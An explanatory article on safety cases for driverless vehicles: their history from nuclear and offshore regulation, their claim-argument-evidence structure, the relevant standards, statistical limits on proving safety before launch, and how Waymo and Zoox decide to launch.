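# Safety cases for autonomous vehicles and whether they should be published before deployment

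## What is a safety case?

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, especially in Britain. Developers of driverless cars and trucks now write them to decide when a vehicle can drive with nobody at the wheel, and some regulators want one before they grant a permit. Automotive Fleet reported that California's 2026 rules require manufacturers to prepare a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. People disagree about whether the public should be able to read safety cases before the vehicles are deployed, and using the term for several different documents confuses the debate.

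### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The claim is the conclusion the writer wants to establish. The evidence includes test results, analyses and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) uses the example of a water heater, which is simple enough to show how a safety case's claim, argument and evidence fit together. Suppose the claim is that a certain heater is acceptably safe in a family house. The argument might be that the heater could injure someone by scalding or bursting, but a thermostat limits the temperature, a relief valve opens if the thermostat fails and pressure builds, and no other danger is large enough to matter. The evidence is the thermostat's test record, the valve's certificate and the installer's pressure check. A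 reader who thinks of electric shock has found a gap in the argument, even though all the evidence is accurate.

Gaps in the reasoning are much harder to see without a written argument. Diemert and Weber describe industries in which engineers follow an established process to collect test results and inspection reports, but nobody writes down why this evidence is relevant to the particular system. Some engineers call such a collection an "implicit safety case". Diemert and Weber think the term contradicts itself, since a safety case requires a documented argument. The argument's form matters less, and writers can use prose, tables or a diagram in a standard notation.

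Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, add context as another item on the list, because claims and evidence hold only for a particular setting. If the heater is moved to an unheated mountain cabin where the pipes freeze, the same test records no longer support the claim. They also point out that safety for road vehicles means the absence of unreasonable risk. Careful development can reduce the risk of an automated vehicle but never remove it, so the writer of a safety case has to show that the residual risk, the part that remains after all the safety measures, is low enough.

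### Piper Alpha

Britain's nuclear industry had safety cases first. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, every plant needs a licence, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case, according to *Safety Cases* by Wilkinson (2002), then an Australian offshore safety official. The wider idea came from Lord Robens's inquiry into workplace safety, which reported in 1972. It rested on two principles. The first is that whoever creates a risk must control it, which is linked to the idea that regulations should set goals instead of dictating solutions. The second is that safety measures should be "reasonably practicable", meaning proportionate to the risk, taking cost into account. As an example of a rule that dictates a solution, Wilkinson cites a 1965 regulation that barred anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and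 tested every safety device on it. Wilkinson's example of a rule that sets a goal is the Factories Act 1961 requirement that dangerous machinery be "securely fenced", which left factories to work out which parts to fence and how.

In 1984, new rules required operators of hazardous plants on land to write safety reports about their own sites. The rules followed an explosion that killed 28 people at a chemical plant in Flixborough in 1974 and a dioxin release in Seveso, Italy, two years later. They did not apply offshore. In the North Sea, every installation had to follow the same rigid regulations, which inspectors enforced, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991).

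On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha platform exploded and burned, and 167 men died. According to a member of Parliament's summary in Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, believed that gas leaked when night staff tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, told the Commons in November 1990 that officials had visited the platform regularly, found deficiencies, and even prosecuted the operator, Occidental, over some of them (Hansard, 1990). Cullen thought the system lacked enough scrutiny of how the company managed safety. In a speech years later, reported by The Press and Journal, he said that the managers had never systematically identified the hazards and had relied on "a qualitative opinion".

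Cullen's main recommendation was that operators write a safety case arguing that each of their installations was safe, and that no new installation start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The government agreed, and the resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that took over offshore safety. Barrell (1992), who ran HSE's offshore division, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* how this differed from the 1984 reports on land, which only had to give certain information. An offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and Barrell saw no sense in demanding a demonstration without judging whether it succeeded.

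Wilkinson thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it rather than from the finished document, and supports this with anecdotes. One operator, while writing its case, noticed excessive lengths of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. Wilkinson also warns from experience that well-run installations sometimes submit poor safety cases, and that poor installations sometimes submit flattering ones.

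### Why a driving test is not enough

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without human supervision. Engineers grade automation on a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering society. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, and at Levels 1 and 2 the car helps a driver who must keep watching the road. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) counts a system as an automated driving system from Level 3, where it drives by itself but may need a human to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi or truck, must be able to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside, without any action by the user (*Testing predictive automated driving systems*, 2022). A Level 5 vehicle, which nobody yet sells, could drive anywhere a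 person can.

Up to Level 4, the system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times and other conditions in which its developer intends it to drive. This domain can be very narrow. For the trial in its *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019), the British transport research company TRL chose a route of less than a mile in a housing development in Greenwich, London, with a 5 mph speed limit, and kept a safety driver on board. The domain supplies much of the context of a safety case, so an argument that a vehicle is safe at 5 mph on that route gives almost no support to the claim that a truck is safe on a motorway.

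A car cannot be licensed in the way a person is, by passing a driving test, because the test is only a small part of what licensing authorities rely on (Koopman and Wagner, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, 2020). An examiner watches a brief stretch of driving, which reveals little about the driver's judgement in strange situations, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way round a flooded junction. The authorities cover that judgement indirectly, with a minimum age and supervised instruction, and they can do so because everyone has long experience of how human abilities develop. *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) asks of a self-driving car, "How do you check that it is old enough to drive?", and nobody has comparable experience with driving software.

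Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, noted in Fortune (2024) that Europe and China already put automated vehicles through basic third-party tests, while the United States relied on companies to certify themselves. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan et al., 2025) proposes a fuller examination, including a "Driver Licensing Test" of 14 scenarios, such as another car cutting in. Each test case is run three times, and a collision in any run means failure. In simulation, Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, failed at least six of the 14 scenarios. A companion test, which simulates whole trips through realistic traffic, put the system's crash rate at about three per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times that of an average human driver.

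A test can therefore catch a bad driver, but a pass is harder to interpret. The 14 scenarios represent 71.5 per cent of crashes in the urban setting that Liu and colleagues studied, and they hold that predetermined scenarios cannot suffice, so they added the traffic simulation. However, the simulation's estimate depends on how accurately it models the way people drive. Both tests also treat the vehicle as a black box, which keeps the examiner impartial but does not show whether the company trains its remote staff properly or would notice a fault that appeared next month. In a safety case, the test result is one piece of evidence, and the developer has to explain what a pass proves and what must cover the rest.

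### Certificates and crash records

A certificate of compliance has a similar limit. It shows that a product met a list of requirements, but the reader has to trust that the list was long enough. Offshore Engineer described the danger in the oil industry, where an operator can follow the letter of the regulations and do nothing more, as if that fulfilled its duty. For driverless vehicles, the list is bound to have gaps. Loba and colleagues argue that nobody can specify everything a vehicle will meet on open roads, and that incomplete requirements lead to incomplete tests. They still want the safety case to include compliance as one branch of the argument.

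Outcome data, meaning records of crashes, injuries and miles driven, are the most direct evidence of safety, but they come late. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer that has run 10 billion miles of simulation, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data, and has driven 10 million test miles without incident. If a hazard turns up at random once every 100 million miles on average, the chance that it never appears in the recorded data is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, and the chance that it never appears in the test driving is about 90 per cent. One such hazard might be tolerable, but if there are a hundred different ones, about 37 will be missing from the data, and the vehicles will encounter one of those 37 about once every 2.7 million miles.

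A developer would probably need billions of miles to be confident in a vehicle's safety from driving alone, which Koopman and Wagner consider infeasible before launch. They describe the problem as circular, because only deployment can settle how safe the vehicle is, but the developer needs some assurance of safety to justify deployment. A company with a large fleet already on the road is better placed than a newcomer, but it changes its software regularly, and repeating all that driving before each update would likely be unaffordable. They propose accepting a well-founded expectation of safety with wide error bars at launch, then narrowing the error bars by monitoring operations closely. They see the safety case as the place to combine the initial expectation with the later monitoring.

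Before launch, a safety case is therefore largely a forecast. It is also the main thing an outsider could examine, since there is no crash record yet.

### Four documents under one name

What the outsider actually gets to examine depends on which document the developer releases. The water heater shows the differences.

| Document | What it contains | The water heater's version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report | A general account, for the public, of the developer's approach to safety | A leaflet about the maker's care for safe hot water |
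| Safety case framework | The outline of claims and methods, without the full evidence or results | "The heater will not scald or burst", broken down into smaller claims, with no test records |
| Abridged safety case | A shortened public version or description of one particular safety case, without confidential detail | The hazards, the thermostat and the valve, with an assurance that both work |
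| Full safety case | The whole argument together with the evidence it refers to | The same argument with the test record, the valve certificate and the pressure check |

A safety report does not have to contain a safety case. Loba and colleagues found that manufacturers' public reports often only imply an argument instead of setting out a coherent one. Developers in the United States can also file voluntary self-assessments with the federal road safety agency, and some of these "read like marketing brochures", according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?*. Like the 1984 safety reports in Barrell's comparison, they give information but do not have to convince anyone.

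Each of the other three could be called a safety case, so "publishing the safety case" can mean releasing any of them. Cieslik and colleagues write that companies had been reluctant to share safety cases openly until Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, shared its own. Aurora shared a framework, which Loba and colleagues note came without evidence for its claims. Under the heading "Publishing safety cases", the November 2023 text of the British Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* for trials instead advises organisers to write a detailed safety case and to make "an abridged, public version" freely available.

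TRL's document for the Greenwich trial is an abridged version of this kind. It lists ten key risks, starting with a collision with a pedestrian, and states that mitigations have reduced them all to a tolerable level. The evidence for each of those decisions is in a separate operational safety case. A resident could see which risks TRL had considered and object if one was missing, but could not check whether the mitigations worked.

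Only the full safety case would allow that, and even then a reader would need to know which version they had. TRL describes its operational safety case as a "live" document under version control, so a copy from launch day can go out of date while the vehicles are still running.

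## What does a safety case for a driverless vehicle contain?

A safety case divides a top-level claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, an analysis or a record to support it directly. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) provides a public template for the upper part of this structure for driverless vehicles. Wagner and Carlan wrote it at Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company that helps developers with safety cases. They released the first nine levels because they think safety should be a condition of deployment and companies should not compete on it, but they withheld the company's templates for the evidence.

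The top-level claim in Wagner and Carlan's template is that the automated driving system is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain, and three branches support it. The developer argues under "Engineer It Right" that its engineers found the hazards and designed the vehicle to deal with them, and under "Operate It Right" that the fleet runs with the precautions the design depends on and that the company will catch hazards it missed. "Live It Right" concerns the company itself, since a reader who distrusts the company has little reason to believe its test reports. Wagner and Carlan found that the five main claims in Aurora's framework fit under these three headings, so the template is at least close to what one developer does.

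"Safe enough" still needs a definition. Loba and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, would have the claim state "the absence of unreasonable risk" instead. With either wording, the developer has to set acceptance criteria, the conditions the evidence must meet before release. A reader who does not know the criteria cannot tell how strong the top-level claim is.

Most of the engineering branch comes from hazard analysis. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and the hazards that could lead to each. They then work out which vehicle functions could cause each hazard, and which components could make those functions fail. Wagner and Carlan have them draw the result as a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of causes that produce a hazard, with an expected rate for every cause. The rates start as a budget, which engineers correct with data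 from simulation and road tests.

### When something breaks

Some hazards come from faults, such as a brake controller that freezes or a camera that loses power. The main standard for these hazards is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers faults in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in situations where that could happen, and how well the people involved could control it. The worse the rating, the more rigorously they must develop and test the relevant parts. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take control, so it usually needs a second way to brake and steer.

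To find the causes, engineers work out how each component could fail and what would follow, a method called failure modes and effects analysis. The evidence includes component failure rates, software test results and fault-injection tests, in which engineers break something on purpose. If the developer claims that a backup brake will stop the vehicle when the main one fails, somebody should have disabled the main brake on a test track and measured the stop.

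### When nothing is broken

A driverless car can also crash with every part working as designed. For example, the system might mistake a person in a dark coat for a shadow. ISO 21448 covers such cases, along with foreseeable misuse, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers search for triggering conditions, circumstances such as low sun or spray from a lorry that lead the system to misjudge a scene.

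Some of these scenarios are already known to be hazardous. Loba and colleagues describe how the developer estimates the risk in each one, sets a tolerable level and adds safety measures until the risk falls to that level. Simulations and track tests of these scenarios can supply the evidence. The developer must also justify the belief that scenarios nobody has thought of will not push the total risk over the limit. The evidence for that is bound to be less direct. It might be a long record of varied road driving in which engineers encounter fewer and fewer surprises.

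UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision, lists things for the developer to consider. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to pieces of black tyre tread on a freshly paved black road, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020). The developer can skip items that do not matter for its vehicle.

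A safety case can also deal with a hazard by excluding it from the operational design domain, but it must then show that the exclusion is safe. The scope of the standard's third edition (UL, 2023) gives the example of a developer that excludes snow. An unforecast snowfall could still catch a vehicle mid-trip, so the developer argues that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow. The developer also presents evidence that snow is so rare in that location that the occasional stopped vehicle is an acceptable risk, which might work in Phoenix but would be a poor argument in Minneapolis.

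Machine learning makes misjudgements harder to predict, because engineers train the software on examples instead of writing rules that a reviewer could read. The analysis first identifies what the learned component must do, such as recognise a pedestrian at a certain distance, and then how the data could be wrong, incomplete or biased. UL 4600 covers both training and test data. The evidence would include a review of what the data contain and results on scenes kept out of training, broken down by factors such as lighting, clothing and body size. Without this breakdown, a serious failure could go unnoticed. If wheelchair users make up 1 per cent of the people in a test set and the system misses half of them, its overall detection rate falls by only half a percentage point.

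Two more specialised guides cover this branch. AMLAS, a process published by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, includes argument patterns for showing that a learned component meets its safety requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives guidance on safety arguments for AI in road vehicles generally.

### Attackers

Failure rates are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attacks. An attacker who can send false commands to the brakes could defeat the main and backup systems together, even if an engineer who considered only random faults might have called that combination very unlikely. Cybersecurity therefore needs its own analysis of what an attacker could reach, by what route and with what result. Cieslik and colleagues point to ISO/SAE 21434 as the relevant standard. Suitable evidence would be reports from specialists who tried to hack the vehicle, and proof that it rejects software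 updates without a valid digital signature.

The general safety standards give limited help with security. UL 4600 requires a security plan and covers physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but leaves most of the detail to others. The 2024 version of Wagner and Carlan's Open Autonomy template had no cybersecurity branch, though they planned to add one, so a developer that completed every part of the template would still have a serious gap in its safety case.

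### Remote staff, mechanics and fire crews

A driverless vehicle depends on many people outside it, including remote assistants who help when it is stuck or cannot determine what to do. The hazard analysis should follow a request for help from start to finish and cover what happens if the connection drops, the video arrives late or the assistant misreads the scene. The developer could support its claims with measured delays, records of lost connections and trials in which trained assistants handle difficult requests.

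UL 4600 covers only part of remote operation. It covers how the vehicle responds to remote commands and whether it transmits data properly. It does not cover the overall safety of remote operation, to the extent that this depends on a person controlling or supervising the vehicle, or how to design a good interface for that person. A developer could therefore conform to UL 4600 without good evidence that its remote operators can do their job, and a reader would need to look for that evidence separately.

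A safety case also has to cover maintenance, because a mechanic might replace a windscreen and leave a camera pointing a few degrees too low. The analysis has to include parts that wear out, get dirty or move out of alignment. Inspection records and calibration checks are the obvious evidence. UL 4600 requires the developer to identify the work it relies on mechanics and inspectors to do, but does not specify how to make sure that work is done properly.

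UL describes a fire scene where a crowd is in the street, hoses and debris are on the ground, the traffic signals are out and injured people are calling driverless taxis to take them to hospital. The vehicle does not have to provide full service in these conditions, but the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable. The third edition also covers the aftermath of a crash. UL Standards & Engagement, which maintains the standard, lists additions in *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) on vehicles left in unsafe positions, parts that might switch on while responders are nearby, and instructions for handling the scene. A developer could use drills with local fire crews to find hazards and collect evidence that the instructions work.

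### The company

The developer's safety management system consists of its safety policies, responsibilities and procedures, including how it handles hazards that staff report. Hazard analysis in this system means looking for ways that decisions could go wrong. Wagner and Carlan warn in particular against using the prospect of later bug fixes as an excuse for low standards at launch, or the immaturity of safe machine learning as an excuse for neglecting well-established practice in the rest of the vehicle.

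Audits, training records and minutes of safety reviews can support this branch. But a sceptical reader would find it more useful to see what happened after an engineer reported a problem, since a company can have excellent procedures that nobody follows. Wagner and Carlan note that audits measure the operation's inputs, not its outputs, so they also want measurements of how the vehicles behave.

### What the standards require

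| Standard | Current edition | Contribution to the safety case | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018; revision in draft | Analysis and control of electrical and electronic faults | Does not deal with misjudgements by equipment that works as designed |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Analysis of hazards that arise without a fault, including foreseeable misuse | Does not deal with faults or attacks |
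| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025; marked for revision | Design, testing and monitoring of the whole automated driving system | Covers only Levels 3 and 4 |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Criteria for building and assessing the whole safety case | Sets no acceptable level of risk and leaves out the effectiveness of human supervision |

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) argues that the first two standards are not enough on their own for driverless vehicles, and recommends combining them with ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600. According to the paper, ISO/TS 5083 adds principles, risk criteria and validation measures for the system as a whole. UL 4600 then shows how to combine everything into an argument that also covers the company's processes and the infrastructure the vehicle relies on.

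Standards are revised, so a developer that claims to follow one should give the year of the edition. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body, lists a draft replacement for the part of ISO 26262 on safety management. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, about seven months after publishing it. ISO/TS 5083 also exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published (ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025)), so many of the vehicles now on the road may be exempt. The American National Standards Institute's store lists the 2023 edition of UL 4600 as the most recent (UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023)).

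UL 4600 requires independent assessment, but the assessor can be an employee of the developer. The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), by a principal contributor to the standard, states that experts within the development team assess the technical substance, while the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. That answer dates from the first edition, but UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) also describes a combination of self-assessment and independent assessment. An employee who is independent of the team that wrote the safety case still depends on the developer for a salary. Mobility Engineering reported that Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the standard's lead technical contributor, encourages developers to hire an outside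 firm.

The standard does not require a developer to show the technical content of its safety case to the public or to any third party. The assessment report gives the degree of conformance but not the contents of the safety case. The developer does not have to announce that it conforms, either. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

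### One branch, drawn out

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly first proposed at the University of York in the 1990s, is a standard way to draw a safety argument. Claims appear as "goals", evidence as "solutions", and the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals below it as a "strategy". *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) explains that an arrow with a solid head leads from a claim to whatever supports it, an arrow with a hollow head leads from a claim to its context, and a small diamond marks a claim that the writer has not yet developed. The arrows may never form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

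In an invented example of one branch of a safety case, a car is travelling at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps into its lane.

| Element | Content | Evidence (the "solution") |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | At 25 mph, the vehicle avoids hitting a pedestrian who steps out | Supported by the three sub-claims |
| Assumption | The road is dry | None in this branch |
| Strategy | Add the distance covered before the brakes act to the braking distance, and compare the total with the detection range | The calculation |
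| Sub-claim: detection range | The system detects the pedestrian at least 14 m away | Track tests with adult-sized and child-sized dummies, by day and night; results on recorded street scenes kept out of training |
| Sub-claim: response time | The brakes act within 0.3 s of detection | Time-stamped logs from the vehicle's computer under its heaviest load |
| Sub-claim: braking | The vehicle slows by at least 7 m/s² | Measured stops with a full load and tyres close to replacement |

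The vehicle covers 11.2 × 0.3 = 3.36 m before the brakes act. Its braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 11.2² ÷ (2 × 7) = 8.96 m. The total is about 12.3 m, which leaves 1.7 m to spare. For simplicity, this assumes the brakes reach full force at once.

Some of the three sub-claims are harder to support than others. Engineers can repeat a braking test until they know the result very well, but pedestrians vary far more than brakes do, and a few hundred runs with dummies will not include somebody carrying a mattress. A reader with limited time should probably spend most of it on the detection evidence.

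In a full safety case, the sub-claims would also have failure rates. Krook and colleagues give an example in which a pedestrian conflict arises once every 1,000 hours and the developer tolerates one low-speed impact every 100,000 hours. The vehicle can then fail in at most one conflict in a hundred, and they divide this allowance among the parts that sense, plan and act. They also use a mathematical proof to check that the sub-claims together imply the goal. Such a proof can rule out gaps in the reasoning, but only within the model. Their proof assumes, for instance, a limit on how fast pedestrians move, which they note somebody still has to check on real roads.

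### Assumptions and defeaters

An assumption is something the writer takes as true without supporting it in that part of the argument. Writing it down lets the reader see when the argument stops applying. If rain cuts the deceleration in the example to 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to about 19 m, and the car hits a pedestrian 14 m ahead at about 14 mph. The developer could add a branch in which the car drives more slowly on wet roads. It could also exclude rain from the operational design domain, but then it would need to explain what the car does when rain starts during a trip.

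A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. In the example, a parked van might hide the pedestrian until the car is 8 m away. The dummies on the test track were in plain view, so the test results can be accurate and still fail to support the detection claim on a street full of vans. At that distance, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 17 mph even if the computer and brakes performed as claimed.

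The developer can answer by making the car slow down beside parked vans. At 19 mph it stops in about 7.7 m, just short of the pedestrian. But the safety case then needs evidence for a new claim, that the system recognises places where someone could be hidden and slows down in time. The car would still hit a pedestrian who emerged 4 m ahead. The developer has to count that collision in the residual risk and narrow the original goal, which is too broad as worded.

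Loba and colleagues' 2025 structure includes a separate "soundness argument", in which the developer explains how it looked for weaknesses in its own reasoning, for example through independent reviews and a search for defeaters. Outsiders can also look for defeaters, and Wagner and Carlan invited everyone to send in any they found in their template. An outsider could spot the parked van from the table above without seeing any test data.

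### Checking the claims on the road

A safety performance indicator is a measurement taken in operation that shows whether a claim still holds. For the pedestrian branch, the developer might track how often the system first detects a pedestrian in plain view at less than 14 m, and how often the brakes take longer than 0.3 s to act. Wagner and Carlan distinguish these indicators, which are meant to reveal that a claim may be false, from evidence, which developers generally collect before an assessment to support the claim.

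They also separate "lagging" indicators, such as crashes and near misses, from "leading" ones, such as sensor malfunctions and missed detections. Lagging indicators measure harm or near-harm directly, but a small fleet produces too few events to draw firm conclusions from. Leading indicators provide data much sooner, but the developer has to keep checking that they predict crashes. At launch, every indicator should be within its limit. If one later shows that a claim is false, the response can go as far as grounding the fleet until engineers find the cause.

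*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) gives the example of automated trucks that are not allowed to drive in heavy snow. One indicator is the rate at which the system fails to detect it. If the rate exceeds its limit, engineers look for the cause and may conclude that the limit was based on a poor assumption and needs adjusting. They may instead have to change the sensors or restrict where the trucks drive, and revise the safety argument to match. Adjusting the limit is much cheaper, so a developer under pressure could be tempted to do it every time the rate is too high. An assessor should ask to see the reasons for each change.

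### A new version needs a new argument

A software update can undermine a safety case even when it improves the vehicle. Suppose an update helps the invented car recognise pedestrians more reliably, but increases its response time from 0.3 s to 0.5 s. The stopping distance rises to about 14.6 m, which is more than the 14 m detection range in the safety case. The new software may also detect people from further away, which would solve the problem, but the developer cannot establish that from tests of the old version. According to UL, UL 4600 requires the developer to argue that it has done enough analysis, simulation and testing for the initial vehicle and again for each software update.

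Repeating everything by hand would be slow, so Wagner and Carlan propose a "live" safety case, which links each claim to the latest test results and uses software to automatically mark the claims a change affects. They admit that this is difficult and time-consuming to set up. Their company has tools for the purpose, so it would gain if developers adopted the idea. They also want safety cases "updated, reviewed, and published" after every safety-relevant change, but they do not specify whether "published" means released to the public.

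The argument should also change during design, before there is a vehicle to update. Loba and colleagues (2026) report that the car industry commonly puts the safety case together only after the other work is finished. Writers who do this tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they already have. Loba and colleagues follow Kelly in recommending a preliminary version once engineers have set the requirements, an interim version after the first design and early tests, and a complete version before the vehicle enters service.

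Their truck example shows how this can help. The template they started from claimed that the truck correctly detects road and weather conditions, and that it detects when it has left its operational design domain, but not that it then responds. They added a claim that detecting the exit triggers a manoeuvre to bring the truck to a safe state, and called for evidence to support it. Finding such a gap during design gives engineers time to design and test the missing response. If they find it just before launch, they may have to delay the launch or argue that the gap is acceptable. However, the example is small, and Loba and colleagues have not yet tested whether working this way leads to safer vehicles.

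## How do developers decide a vehicle is safe enough to launch?

Developers decide to launch based on a predicted death rate, because no new fleet can drive enough test miles to measure the rate first. If fatal crashes happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. A developer whose fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n.

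For three million miles without a death, that limit is one death per million miles. American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, or one per 91 million, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. So a vehicle could drive three million miles without a death and still have a death rate up to 91 times that of ordinary traffic. The multiple is about 98 using the rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second.

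A developer's vehicles would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to rule out a death rate worse than the 2025 average. A hundred vehicles that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 55 years to drive that far. One death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. After every software update, someone would also have to decide whether the earlier miles still count.

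Crashes that injure people or damage property are far more common than deaths, so a developer can measure their rates sooner. But Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that it is unclear how well these rates predict deaths. They also worry that, because every vehicle in a fleet has the same computer driver, a faulty update or a power cut that darkens the traffic lights could cause many severe crashes at once. The 3/n rule assumes that crashes are independent, so a clean record is even weaker evidence if they come in clusters.

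### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo runs robotaxis in several American cities. The top-level claim of its safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) divides the hazards behind that claim into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its systems, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from the way the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious person getting into the car. The layers overlap, and a hazard in one can sometimes be addressed in another. For example, Waymo could deal with an obstructed view by moving a sensor or by making the car slow down.

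For each release, Waymo's staff work through twelve criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025).

| Criterion | What Waymo's staff examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and verified the requirements that came out of them |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
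| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that has not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the system copes when other road users cause a conflict, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, slows down or gets stranded |
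| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios and the expected rate of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could seriously injure someone, and how often staff discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, assuming the worst plausible outcome of each |
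| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet in service, with the option of suspending it |

Some of these criteria check that staff have done their work, while others, such as collision avoidance testing, measure how the car performs. In this testing, Waymo predicts how its system would respond to a conflict that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out, and compares the result with that of a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger. The system's score depends on which of them crashes and how badly someone would be hurt. Waymo sets a minimum score for each group of scenarios, so a release could do worse than the simulated driver in one scenario and still pass if it did better in others.

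Waymo predicts collision risk by combining data on collisions and near misses from testing and past service with simulations of how those events might have turned out. Reviewers compare the predicted rates with an adjusted human benchmark, consider how confident they can be in the difference, and look for any deterioration since the last release.

Waymo's senior staff weigh the twelve results as a set. They do not add them together because, as Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2025, a complete numerical sum of risks from such different sources was "not currently achievable". This avoids giving a precise number to something nobody can measure precisely, but it also makes the decision hard to check, since two careful groups could read the same twelve reports and disagree about whether to launch.

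Approval usually comes with limits. Waymo can exclude denser fog from the operational design domain, release new software to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than another. A mileage cap limits the harm if the safety prediction is wrong, but it doesn't reduce the risk per mile. If a release would cause one serious crash every 10 million miles, capping it at a million miles reduces the expected number of serious crashes to 0.1, but a pedestrian crossing in front of one of the cars is in as much danger as without the cap.

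### Zoox's sum

Zoox, which Amazon owns, does try to combine its evidence into an overall safety assessment. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so Zoox could not build up miles in it with a human driver supervising, as Waymo did in ordinary cars. "We had to go with a more analytical simulation, data-based approach," Qi Hommes, the vice president in charge of the work, said in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*.

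Zoox divides the risk among the driving software, the vehicle and the operation of the fleet. For the software, Zoox uses one set of simulations to find the conditions in which a collision is most likely, then tries variations on them. Engineers weight the results by how often the real fleet meets such conditions. In another set, Zoox replays recorded drives with the latest software, mainly rare and dangerous moments. It stages some situations on a closed course because simulators reproduce them poorly. Before the vehicle can drive unsupervised, the same software also has to qualify on public roads in converted test cars with human drivers watching it.

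Zoox bases its estimates for the vehicle on fault analysis and fault-injection tests. For operations, it estimates how often its remote staff will make mistakes and how often their tools will fail. The staff advise the robotaxi when it requests help, for example by approving a different route, but they do not steer it.

The total is a predicted number of miles per collision, per injury and per death, counting harm to anyone involved. Zoox compares it with a benchmark for human drivers that it builds from federal crash and mileage data. Since 25 mph streets and 55 mph roads have different risks, Zoox weights the human rates by the mix of roads its robotaxis use.

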